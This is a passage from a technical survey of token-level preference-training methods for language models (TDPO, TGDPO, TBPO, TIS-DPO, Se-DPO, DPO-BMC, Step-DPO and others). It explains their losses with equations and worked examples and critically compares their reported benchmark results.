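The loss in the first version, TDPO₁, has the unwanted side effect of falling if the model drifts further from the reference model along the chosen response. In the second version, TDPO₂, Zeng and colleagues treat K(y_w) as a constant when computing the gradient, and they multiply the difference between the KL terms by a factor α. With Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and α at 0.5, they report an accuracy of 67.3% for TDPO₂, 60.1% for TDPO₁ and 59.4% for DPO. TDPO₂'s answers were also more varied than DPO's, with an entropy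 of 4.9 against 3.2.

### TGDPO and the rewards of an earlier model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, also start from the choice of each token, but they multiply β by a weight that depends on a token reward from another model. This gives the general weighted loss with an extra term, δ, which contains the normalising constants. The probability that judges prefer the chosen response becomes σ(φ + δ), where φ is the weighted margin. Zhu and colleagues drop δ, arguing that it does not depend on the model being trained, so any change that raises φ also raises σ(φ + δ).

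The argument is correct for one pair with one label, but not for an average over many comparisons, because δ changes how strongly each comparison affects the shared parameters. If 75% of judges prefer one response, the best value of φ + δ is log 3, or about 1.1, so the best φ is about 0.1 when δ is 1 and about 1.1 without δ.

The paper uses the same argument to obtain R-DPO, whose length penalty is also a constant for each pair. Such constants can change the trained model, since in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment the smaller model's answers were 74 tokens shorter with R-DPO than with DPO. The weighted loss is a reasonable heuristic, but it does not follow exactly from the preference model.

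In practice, Zhu and colleagues first train a model with DPO and take its token rewards, r̂_t. They then train again from the start, with weights of 1 + αr̂_t in the chosen response and 1 − αr̂_t in the rejected one. A weight below one weakens the push on a token without reversing it. Multiplying out the weights gives

$$\varphi = m + \alpha\beta \Big[\sum_{t} \hat r_t(y_w)\, \ell_t(y_w) + \sum_{t} \hat r_t(y_l)\, \ell_t(y_l)\Big]$$

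The added term has the same sign for both responses, so in either one it favours raising the probability of tokens that the earlier model made more likely and lowering the probability of those it made less likely. TGDPO is therefore DPO plus a term that encourages the model to imitate an earlier DPO model.

Zhu and colleagues tested TGDPO in four settings, using Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each model generated its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. TGDPO's win rate was higher than DPO's by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. The researchers had tuned DPO's settings, so these gains are more credible than gains over an untuned baseline. TDPO scored within one point of DPO on both benchmarks, but the researchers had set its KL scale to 0.01, which makes its extra term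 small.

The published settings make it hard to explain the gains by token weights. For Llama 3 8B with pairs chosen by the reward model PairRM, α was 0.5 and the earlier model's β was 0.01, so a token that the earlier model had made seven times as likely would get a weight of only 1.01. TGDPO still reached a win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, about nine points above the 34.8% for DPO with the same β of 0.1 in the main loss. For Llama 3.2, where the same token would get a weight of about 1.4, the gain over tuned DPO was the largest of the four settings.

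The quality of the token rewards also seemed to matter little. Zhu and colleagues took rewards from two DPO models with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%. Training with these rewards gave 42.8% and 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and 34.3% both times on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it could also mean that accurate token rewards contribute little to the gain.

The source of the token rewards had a larger effect when training started from a model without preference training. TGDPO then scored 12.8% with DPO's rewards and 26.9% with SimPO's, compared with 9.9% for DPO and 16.4% for SimPO. The run with SimPO's rewards also used a β one-tenth as large in the main loss, so the rewards may not account for the whole difference.

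TGDPO tolerated longer training better than DPO. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 30.7%, almost the same as the original model's, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

### Comparing tokens at the same position

TDPO and TGDPO still make one comparison per pair. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, make one at every position. In their loss, TBPO, the chance that the chosen response's token t beats the rejected response's token t is

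$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y_{w,t}) - S(s^l_t, y_{l,t})\big)$$

where s^w_t and s^l_t are the two texts before that position. The score S is Q_ref in one version, TBPO-Q, and the advantage A_ref in the other, TBPO-A.

Because the two texts differ, the normalising constants don't cancel here either. TBPO-Q estimates log Z(s) with a small network attached to the language model. The margin at position t is then

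$$u_t = \beta\big[\ell_t(y_w) - \ell_t(y_l)\big] + \beta\big[\log Z(s^w_t) - \log Z(s^l_t)\big]$$

If the chosen text is already in a better state before position t, the second bracket is positive and the next token gets less of the credit. TBPO-A uses a difference between KL divergences for the same purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues take the loss from a family used to estimate ratios between probabilities. In the limit that their published settings imply, it is

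$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{-u_t} - u_t - 1}{4}, \qquad T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to u_t has magnitude 1/2 at a margin of zero, as in DPO. As the margin grows, the magnitude falls to 1/4 rather than to zero as in DPO, so a position keeps influencing training even after the model has learned it. The sum stops at the end of the shorter response. If a 200-token response has its only error at token 150 and the other response has 100 tokens, the loss leaves out the token with the error.

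When the two bridge sentences differ only in the year, comparing by position works well. The shared opening cancels, and 1932 faces 1923. Suppose, however, that the rejected sentence begins "The famous Sydney Harbour Bridge". Every later word moves one place to the right:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Sydney | Harbour | Bridge | opened | in | 1932 | and | carries | road |
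| Rejected | famous | Sydney | Harbour | Bridge | opened | in | 1923 | and | carries |

The tenth token is now "road" in one sentence and "carries" in the other, and comparing the two words alone is meaningless. With Q_ref as the score, the comparison is between two unfinished texts, and the one that the reference model would finish better scores higher. Suppose again that a correct sentence earns a reward of 0.2 and that the reference model writes 1932 with probability 0.20. At position 7, the chosen text has the right year and is worth 0.2. The rejected text has reached only "opened in" and is worth 0.04, because the model still has a 0.20 chance of writing the right year. The chosen text therefore scores higher at this position, even though "in" is not a mistake.

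At positions 2 to 6, both texts have a value of 0.04, so the preference model predicts an even split. The loss still treats the chosen response as the winner at every position. It raises the probability of "Harbour" after "The Sydney" and lowers that of "Sydney" after "The famous", although no judge objected to either. Nguyen and colleagues deny that they merely copy the label to every position. The correction for the preceding text adjusts the comparisons, but it can't help where the two texts are equally good.

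Nguyen and colleagues also use an odd rule to combine positions. They multiply the probabilities, so a response is preferred only if it is preferred at every position. Two identical responses of 13 tokens would each be preferred with a probability of about 1 in 8,000 instead of one half. Their proof that the loss recovers the best policy assumes this rule, a model with enough capacity, and data that cover every possible text.

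Despite these problems, TBPO did well in experiments. Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. BPO applies the same family of losses to whole responses, and TIS-DPO weights tokens using two other models.

| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.6 | 63.8 |
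| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO without the correction | – | 68.4 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

BPO did worse than DPO on both models, so the shape of the loss alone is unlikely to explain TBPO's lead. On Llama, the correction accounts for about half of the gain over DPO. The improvement was largest on reasoning, where TBPO-A scored 79.2% on grade-school mathematics problems and DPO scored 74.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the loss helps a model set up a problem correctly at the start, but they support this with only two selected examples.

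To control for length, they also fitted a model of how answer length affects the judge on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, then estimated win rates for answers of equal length. TBPO came first with both judge models, and models trained with it gave shorter answers than those trained with the other methods, so its lead does not come from longer answers.

### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, return to a single comparison with weighted tokens. They start from an ideal dataset in which the expected reward of the next token is the same at every position, so that equal weights would be appropriate. The distribution closest to the real data that meets this condition is

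$$q^*(z \mid s) = \frac{q(z \mid s)}{k\, e^{\mu r(s,z)}}$$

where q gives the probabilities of the next token z in the real data after the text s, r(s,z) is the token's reward, and k and μ are constants for a given s. The denominator is the token's weight, w_t. Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate averages over q* using samples from q, by dividing each sample's contribution by w_t. Dividing a token's reward by w_t has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by w_t, so in the final loss w_t multiplies the token's log-ratio. The loss also contains TDPO's KL terms with the same weights.

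The true token rewards are unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from two models, π⁺ and π⁻, which lean towards good and bad responses:

$$w_t = e^{\mu\, \text{clamp}(d_t,\; -0.5,\; 1.5)}, \qquad d_t = \log \pi^+(z \mid s) - \log \pi^-(z \mid s)$$

Here z is token t and s is the text before it. The clamp replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. The paper sets μ to 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, although the theory requires calculating it for each text.

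The paper tries three ways of making the two models:

- prompting one model to be a harmless assistant and then a harmful one
- fine-tuning one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones
- training one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels

In the bridge pair, suppose π⁺ gives 1932 a probability of 40% and π⁻ gives it 10%. The log-ratio is 1.39, so the weight is 4. If they give 1923 probabilities of 30% and 60%, the log-ratio is −0.69, which the clamp raises to −0.5, and the weight is 1.65. Both years get more weight than a word to which the two models give the same probability. But if the models give different probabilities to a word in the shared opening, that word has a different weight in each response and no longer cancels.

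The limits also favour the chosen response, whose tokens can have weights from 0.61 to 4.48, compared with 0.22 to 1.65 for tokens in the rejected response. Part of any gain might therefore come from emphasising the chosen response as a whole, much as DPO-Shift does by shrinking the rejected response's reward. In Liu and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the chosen response's weighted reward rose during training, whereas the rewards of both responses fell under DPO.

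They trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and measured the share of answers to harmful requests that the Llama Guard classifier labeled safe.

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% |
| TDPO | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO, contrasting prompts | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7% |
| The last version with equal weights | 74.9% |
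| The last version with random weights | 21% |
| The last version without the KL terms | 95.3% |

The best version scored 8.0 for helpfulness on ordinary requests and DPO scored 7.9, so the model did not become safer by being less helpful. For Llama 2, the paper reports identical figures for the prompted version and TDPO on all eight automatic measures, so one of these rows may be a mistake. Prompting worked better when the model had written the training responses itself, with 68.3% safe answers compared with 49.8% for DPO.

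The difference between estimated and equal weights is large, and the KL terms explain little of it. But the random weights are a poor control. Liu and colleagues drew them from the range −0.5 to 1.5, so if the draws were uniform, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. A fairer test would shuffle the estimated weights among the tokens of each response, which would keep their average and spread. Another would give every token in a response that response's average weight, to show how much of the gain comes from favouring the chosen response.

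TIS-DPO's advantage was much smaller outside safety. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, it beat DPO by only about half a point on the six benchmarks, and its answers varied less than those of any other method they compared. The method may work better for safety because a few words, such as a refusal at the start, often determine whether an answer is safe.

### Weights that change during training

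Token rewards shift during a DPO run, so weights calculated beforehand can become outdated. In Se-DPO, Zhao and colleagues recalculate them at every step from the model's current rewards. They treat each measured reward as the true reward r*_t plus noise with variance σ_t². If the noise is independent between tokens, the weights that keep a fixed amount of signal with the least noise are

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

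If two tokens have equally large true rewards but one measurement has four times the variance, that token gets a quarter of the weight.

Neither quantity is observable, so Zhao and colleagues use the size of the current token reward in place of |r*_t| and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token in place of σ_t². They use a small network to turn these two numbers into a weight, then scale the weights in each response to average one. They train this network with the same preference loss as the language model. They keep every weight at one for an initial period because the rewards start at zero and are mostly noise at first.

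The paper also presents a larger weight as a weaker KL penalty at that token, but this doesn't follow from its equations. If β_t is the strength of the penalty, the token's reward is β_t times its log-ratio plus a constant. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives a weight of β_t/β, the inverse of the paper's β/β_t. Se-DPO is still a valid weighted loss, and tokens with large weights do move further in training.

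A more practical risk is that early mistakes reinforce themselves. The size of a token's reward measures how much training has already changed that token's probability. If training first makes the harmless ending after 1923 less likely, as in policy B, those words have the rewards of largest magnitude and may then receive the most weight. The adjustment for uncertainty removes some noise, but it can't distinguish a harmless phrase from an error when the reference model is confident about both.

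The table compares results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Either PairRM or another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the training pairs. The figures for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are win rates, and those for MT-Bench are grades.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, PairRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.6% | 30.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
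| DPO | 41.7% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 36.2% | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| TGDPO | 43.9% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 40.5% | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Fixed token weights | 42.3% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 38.3% | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2% | 50.6% | 42.6% | 43.3% | 7.4 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO had the highest win rates, but its MT-Bench grades fell below those of the original model. A change in length or style could produce this pattern, because the win rates are not adjusted for length and judges tend to favour longer answers. The figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues reused them. Small differences in how the two groups ran the benchmarks could therefore affect the comparison. For the two smaller models, training changed only a small set of added parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, Se-DPO scored higher than TGDPO with Gemma 2 2B but lower with Llama 3.2 3B.

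### Other sources of weights

GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, reduces the penalty on a rejected token where that penalty would harm the chosen response. This suits the bridge pair. Lowering the probability of "carries" after 1923 also tends to lower it after 1932, so the penalty on "carries" should shrink. Lowering the probability of 1923 makes 1932 more likely, so the penalty on the wrong year can stay. GAW-PO might also reduce the penalty on an error if the error's gradient happens to resemble that of something correct in the chosen response.

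The simplest weights depend on a token's position. Zhu and colleagues discuss a loss, D²PO, that multiplies the weight by a constant below one at each successive token. With a constant of 0.99, an error at token 400 would have a weight of about 0.02. Zhao and colleagues list other sources of weights, including learned masks and the model's own evaluation when prompted. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* takes weights from the attention mechanism, which controls how a model combines information from different positions.

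The losses differ more in running time than expected from their formulas. Nguyen and colleagues timed four of them on the same hardware, and DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes.

| Loss | Source of the weights or extra terms | Cost beyond DPO |
|---|---|---|
| TDPO | KL divergence at each position | 1.33 times the training time |
| TBPO | a comparison at each position, corrected for the preceding text | 1.41 to 1.54 times the training time |
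| TIS-DPO | two models trained with DPO in opposite directions | 3.04 times the training time |
| TGDPO | token rewards from a finished DPO model | an earlier DPO run |
| Se-DPO | current token rewards and the reference model's uncertainty | a small network |

### Better credit or better scores

These experiments show that changing how a loss treats tokens can improve a model's scores, but higher scores are weak evidence that the weights identify the right words. Win rates and benchmark accuracy measure the finished model, which can improve because training is more stable, because the loss favours the chosen response, or because a second run builds on an earlier one. Liu and colleagues also examine the weights directly. In a pair of answers about using hacked customer data, safety-related words have high weights in the good answer and words promoting harm have high weights in the bad one,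 with some noise. They give further examples and use GPT-4 to evaluate the weights, but a language model's judgment of which words matter is weaker evidence than errors that people have marked.

Researchers could use ProcessBench to test directly how often the largest weights fall in the first wrong step, and compare that rate with the rates for random weights and for weights based only on how surprising each token is. A method could fail this test and still be useful for training, but its gains would then need another explanation.

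Tuning is one such explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' PairRM setting, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.9 points, about three times TGDPO's gain over tuned DPO. Nguyen and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for DPO, so some of TBPO's lead might disappear with a better β. Neither experiment combines the length control of the TBPO experiment, which is the best, with a baseline as well tuned as the one in the TGDPO experiment.

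All the weights in these losses are estimates, usually from models trained on the same whole-response labels. If those labels don't show which words mattered, a second model trained on them can't reliably recover that information. Edits and human marks can supply it directly by recording where a response went wrong.

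## Edited pairs, marked spans and step labels

Developers can put the finer information into the training data instead of estimating it. They can edit one response so that the pair differs only where it matters, mark the words that are wrong, or end the comparison right after the first mistake.

### Editing the rejected response

Most pairs contain two responses written separately, so many of their differences have nothing to do with why one is better. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, had GPT-4 correct the rejected response with as few changes as possible, using the chosen response as a guide. The corrected text then replaces the chosen response. Their method, DPO-BMC, also gives extra weight to each token that differs between the two versions:

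$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\right)$$

The cap δ is between 2 and 3, and all other tokens keep a weight of one. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge pair, if the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.60 and 1923 a probability of 0.20, a cap of 3 gives them weights of 2.7 and 4, respectively. The shared opening still cancels, because its words have equal weights in both responses.

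The rule gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. Jiang and colleagues observed that the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability, while later ones have high probabilities because they follow naturally from it. The rule therefore concentrates the penalty where the error starts. But if the model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9, that year gets a weight of only 2.1.

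The edited pairs and the weights were tested separately. Llama 2 7B answered the questions and mathematics problems. The last two columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Questions | Mathematics | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.0% | 47.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| DPO | 61.3% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| Token weights only | 62.5% | 48.8% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
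| Edited pairs only | 63.4% | 49.1% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| DPO-BMC | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 20.8% |

The edited pairs helped more than the weights in every column, but on AlpacaEval 2 they mainly shortened answers. Llama 3's answers were about a quarter shorter than with DPO, and its win rate without the length adjustment fell from 14.8% to 14.4%.

Some of the gain may also come from GPT-4's writing, since GPT-4 wrote the new chosen responses. In another version, GPT-4 kept the original chosen response and damaged a copy of it to create a close rejected one. Llama 3 then reached 18.9%, only 1.2 points above the weighted loss on the original pairs. The gain was 2.1 points on questions and zero on mathematics. Closeness alone therefore seems to help less than the table suggests.

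Jiang and colleagues also report that plain DPO gives nearly uniform rewards to tokens, but their only evidence is the one pair described earlier, where DPO-BMC gave higher rewards to important words such as "descending order". On a held-out part of UltraFeedback, DPO-BMC's average reward margin was 0.74, compared with 0.54 for DPO, and its reward accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 72.2%. The accuracy gain is small, and the wider margin may only mean that the model moved further from the reference.

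### Injecting errors into correct solutions

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) edit in the opposite direction in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, adding errors to correct solutions. Their method, RISE, samples five solutions to a mathematics problem and picks one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. The same model then rewrites each step of the correct solution to include a small error, such as a changed number, two swapped terms or a missing part of a calculation. Each edit changes only about ten tokens, and a filter removes pairs that differ too much.

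Xu and colleagues combine a DPO loss on the two full solutions with a DPO loss on one to three edited steps per problem. Training on near-identical pairs can make the correct text less likely, so they add a likelihood term with a weight of 0.05 that applies only when the correct text's probability falls below its value under the reference model.

RISE raised the accuracy of Qwen2 7B from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 52.2% to 59.9% on the harder MATH dataset. Most of the gain on MATH came from the ordinary pairs of full solutions, since the edited steps contributed only 1.8 of the 7.7 points. The likelihood term added about 0.3 points. Qwen2's accuracy fell when the researchers used more than one edited step per problem.

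Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the first error in each failed solution. They checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found 46 correct. RISE reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms, while standard DPO did not. This reduction is better evidence of learning from fine differences than overall accuracy is, because the edits introduced those kinds of error.

### Code before and after a fix

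Programming provides close pairs because a small fix can turn a failing program into a working one. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a task, a program and tests, then revise the program until it passed, up to five times. The share of programs that passed rose from 36.7% to 67.5%. They used the working version as the chosen response and an earlier version as the rejected one. Filtering out trivial changes left 59,302 pairs.

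A line-by-line comparison identifies the set D of tokens on lines of the rejected program that the fix changed or removed. With ℓ_t(y) as the log-ratio of token t in response y, the margin in their loss, which they call focal alignment, is

$$m_{\text{focal}} = \beta \sum_{t} \ell_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t \in D} \ell_t(y_l)$$

The loss includes the whole working program but only the faulty lines of the failing one. The table gives average scores on nine programming tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder, both losses also include a likelihood term on the chosen program.

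| Training | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | CodeQwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 49.3 | 43.9 |
| Without the mask | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.7 |
| With the mask | 48.8 | 52.5 | 56.3 |

Without the mask, these close pairs either brought no average gain or made the models worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the identical code in both responses.

But the mask also stops shared code from canceling, because that code now counts only in the chosen program. If training raises the log-probability of 200 shared tokens by 0.1 each, the margin grows by 2 at a β of 0.1, even if the model learns nothing about the bug. The loss therefore partly trains the model to imitate working programs. Imitation alone did nearly as well. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on the fixed programs raised its average on four of the tests from 63.6 to 80.4, and the masked loss reached 81.9. For CodeQwen1.5,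 fine-tuning raised the average from 77.7 to 80.8, and the masked loss reached 82.2.

Wu and colleagues also tried computing the loss on only the changed lines in both programs, and the models lost their basic ability to write code. This loss does nothing to preserve the rest of the program, although the bridge example might suggest that it is ideal because it puts all the weight on the decisive words. Their learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate that Jiang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used, may have made the damage worse.

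### Error spans in translation

People can also mark errors directly, without a second response. Professional translators do this at an annual machine translation competition, where they mark each wrong passage and grade its severity. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained translation models on about 59,000 translations with such marks. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), uses the following loss for a marked passage:

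$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t\Big)$$

Here p_t is the probability of token t, and w is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. The model learns to imitate the text before the first error. Correct text after that error doesn't count, because it continues a sentence the model should not have begun.

Multiplying the token probabilities across the passage affects which tokens the penalty falls on. Suppose a translation wrongly says "disguise", which the tokeniser splits into "dis", with a probability of 0.30, and "guise", with a probability of 0.99. The mistake is in choosing "dis", because "guise" is then the only sensible way to finish the word. With a separate penalty of −log(1 − p) for each token, the total size of the gradient on the logits would be 0.6 for "dis" and 2.0 for "guise", so the penalty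 would mostly fall on the wrong token. With the product, the sizes are 0.6 for "dis" and less than 0.01 for "guise".

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of translations of the same text, preferring the translation whose errors were less severe in total. The models had about 600 million parameters. MetricX and COMET are automatic measures of quality, and lower MetricX scores are better.

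| Training | English–German, MetricX | English–German, COMET | Chinese–English, MetricX | Chinese–English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Imitating all translations | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| TWA | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

TWA beat DPO on three of the four measures and roughly matched it on the fourth, although both used the same marks. For German, imitating only the correct tokens lowered MetricX from 3.57 to 3.49, penalising the errors lowered it to 3.33, and ignoring correct text after the first error lowered it to 2.94. The largest gain therefore came from leaving out text like "and carries road and rail traffic" after the wrong year. For Chinese, leaving out such text made little difference.

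The form of the penalty also matters. The gradient of TWA's penalty shrinks towards zero as the passage becomes unlikely. When the researchers instead minimised the passage's log-probability, which has no lower limit, MetricX rose to 3.48 for German and 4.73 for Chinese.

Marked spans help less when good examples are available. With human reference translations added, imitating only the references and error-free translations scored 2.95 for German, compared with 2.88 for TWA.

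### One step after a shared beginning

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compare single reasoning steps. Given a problem x and the correct steps s_1 to s_{k−1}, a pair contains a correct next step and a wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

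The shared steps would cancel in ordinary DPO too, but here the comparison ends after step k, so training doesn't penalise valid reasoning that follows from the mistake.

Lai and colleagues built 10,000 such pairs and reported a gain of nearly 3 percentage points on MATH for models with more than 70 billion parameters, after fewer than 500 training steps. Qwen2 72B reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. They also found that steps written by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, because those steps were unlike the model's own text.

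Xu, Yu and colleagues compare RISE with Step-DPO on MATH. Their 7B model scored 59.9%, against 55.8% for the Step-DPO version of Qwen2 7B, but with 72B models Step-DPO scored higher, 70.8% to 69.8%. Training on injected errors can therefore work about as well as training on located ones, without an outside judge.

In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead train a process reward model to score all the steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that other developers get step labels from stronger models or from tree search, which explores many continuations of a solution. Step-Controlled DPO, described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), avoids the search for errors by generating solutions that go wrong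 at a chosen step.

The source of the label affects what the model learns. *GPO* (2025) analyses pairs of next steps generated by the reference model, with preferences that depend on each step's advantage A under that model. It proves that, for such pairs, the best policy under step-level DPO also maximises the average log-probability of the reference model's steps, weighted by exp(A/β). Like labels from sampled completions, these preferences depend on a step's chance of leading to success, not on whether the step is correct.

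### Choosing pairs by the density of useful differences

An edited pair has few irrelevant differences, but developers often have only a pool of independent responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for choosing pairs from such a pool. The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

where r_Δ is the difference between the rewards that a separate reward model gives the two responses. The edit distance e_Δ counts the token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator estimates the useful difference and the denominator the total difference.

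Two independent responses with a reward difference of 0.03, an edit distance of 430 and a log-probability difference of 120 have a DCRM of about 0.000014. A pair with the same reward difference that differs in one token and by 1.1 nats has a DCRM of about 0.0024, which is 180 times as high. If the second pair's reward difference were only 0.003, its DCRM would still be about 18 times that of the independent pair. DCRM could therefore rank nearly worthless pairs highly if a pool contained many near-copies, although independent sampling rarely produces them.

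Huang and Goyal trained several models on datasets built from the UltraFeedback prompts. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlations for edit distance, log-probability difference and reward difference alone were −0.51, −0.55 and 0.43, so DCRM, which combines all three, predicted the improvement only slightly better than distance alone.

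They then used DCRM to choose pairs, instead of always pairing the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. With Llama 3.2 1B and its own responses, the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. With Llama 2 7B it stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because that model's responses were already similar. When the researchers ignored the reward difference and chose the closest pairs, Llama 2's win rate was only 14.8%, against 12.6% before training, so closeness is useful only if the remaining difference between the responses matters.

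### Weak pairs and the direction of improvement

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference training can work even when neither response is good. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model that already writes better than both. They trained Tülu 3 8B, after its supervised fine-tuning, to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

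In a controlled experiment, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and researchers trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards three headings, while DPO moved it far beyond any example, until nearly every word became a heading. The pairs showed that more headings were better but not when to stop. Training on such pairs is useful when more is always better, as with accuracy, but harmful when a response can have too much of a quality.

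Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier, whose accuracy depends on the cosine α between its parameters and the true ones. A student with cosine α_0 learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, α_c, to those of a worse one, α_r. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to accuracies of about 80% for the student and 60% and 53% for the teachers. The left side is then 0.072, so N must be below 0.09. If errors point in random directions in 10,000 dimensions, N is typically about 0.008, and the weak teachers help. But if training continues indefinitely, the student ends up following only the difference between the teachers, with an accuracy of about 55%. Language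 models trained on similar text may also share errors, which would make N larger.

When Tülu was trained on 21 datasets that paired responses from Qwen models of different sizes, its benchmark scores rose with the quality gap between the responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o, then levelled off. The two datasets that paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B and 14B models made Tülu worse. The probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

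Huang and Goyal got a worse result from a similar shortcut. They always preferred Gemma 2 9B's responses to Mistral 7B's, and Llama 3.2 1B's win rate fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. Gemma and Mistral also differ in style, including their use of emojis, and about 30% of the labels conflicted with a reward model's judgments. The Qwen models belong to one family, and only 19.5% of the labels for the Qwen pairs conflicted with GPT-4o's judgments. Differences in style and label accuracy may therefore explain the conflicting results.

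### When close pairs help

Delta learning doesn't need close pairs because the irrelevant differences partly average out over hundreds of thousands of prompts, leaving a general direction of improvement. This suits broad skills much better than teaching one date or fixing one kind of bug, where few pairs contain the relevant difference. Close pairs isolate that difference, but training on them can also lower the probability of the chosen response.

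The useful information comes from the decisive tokens, while much of the risk comes from the identical text after them. The methods that worked on very close pairs changed how the loss treats that identical text, gave the chosen text extra support, or did both.

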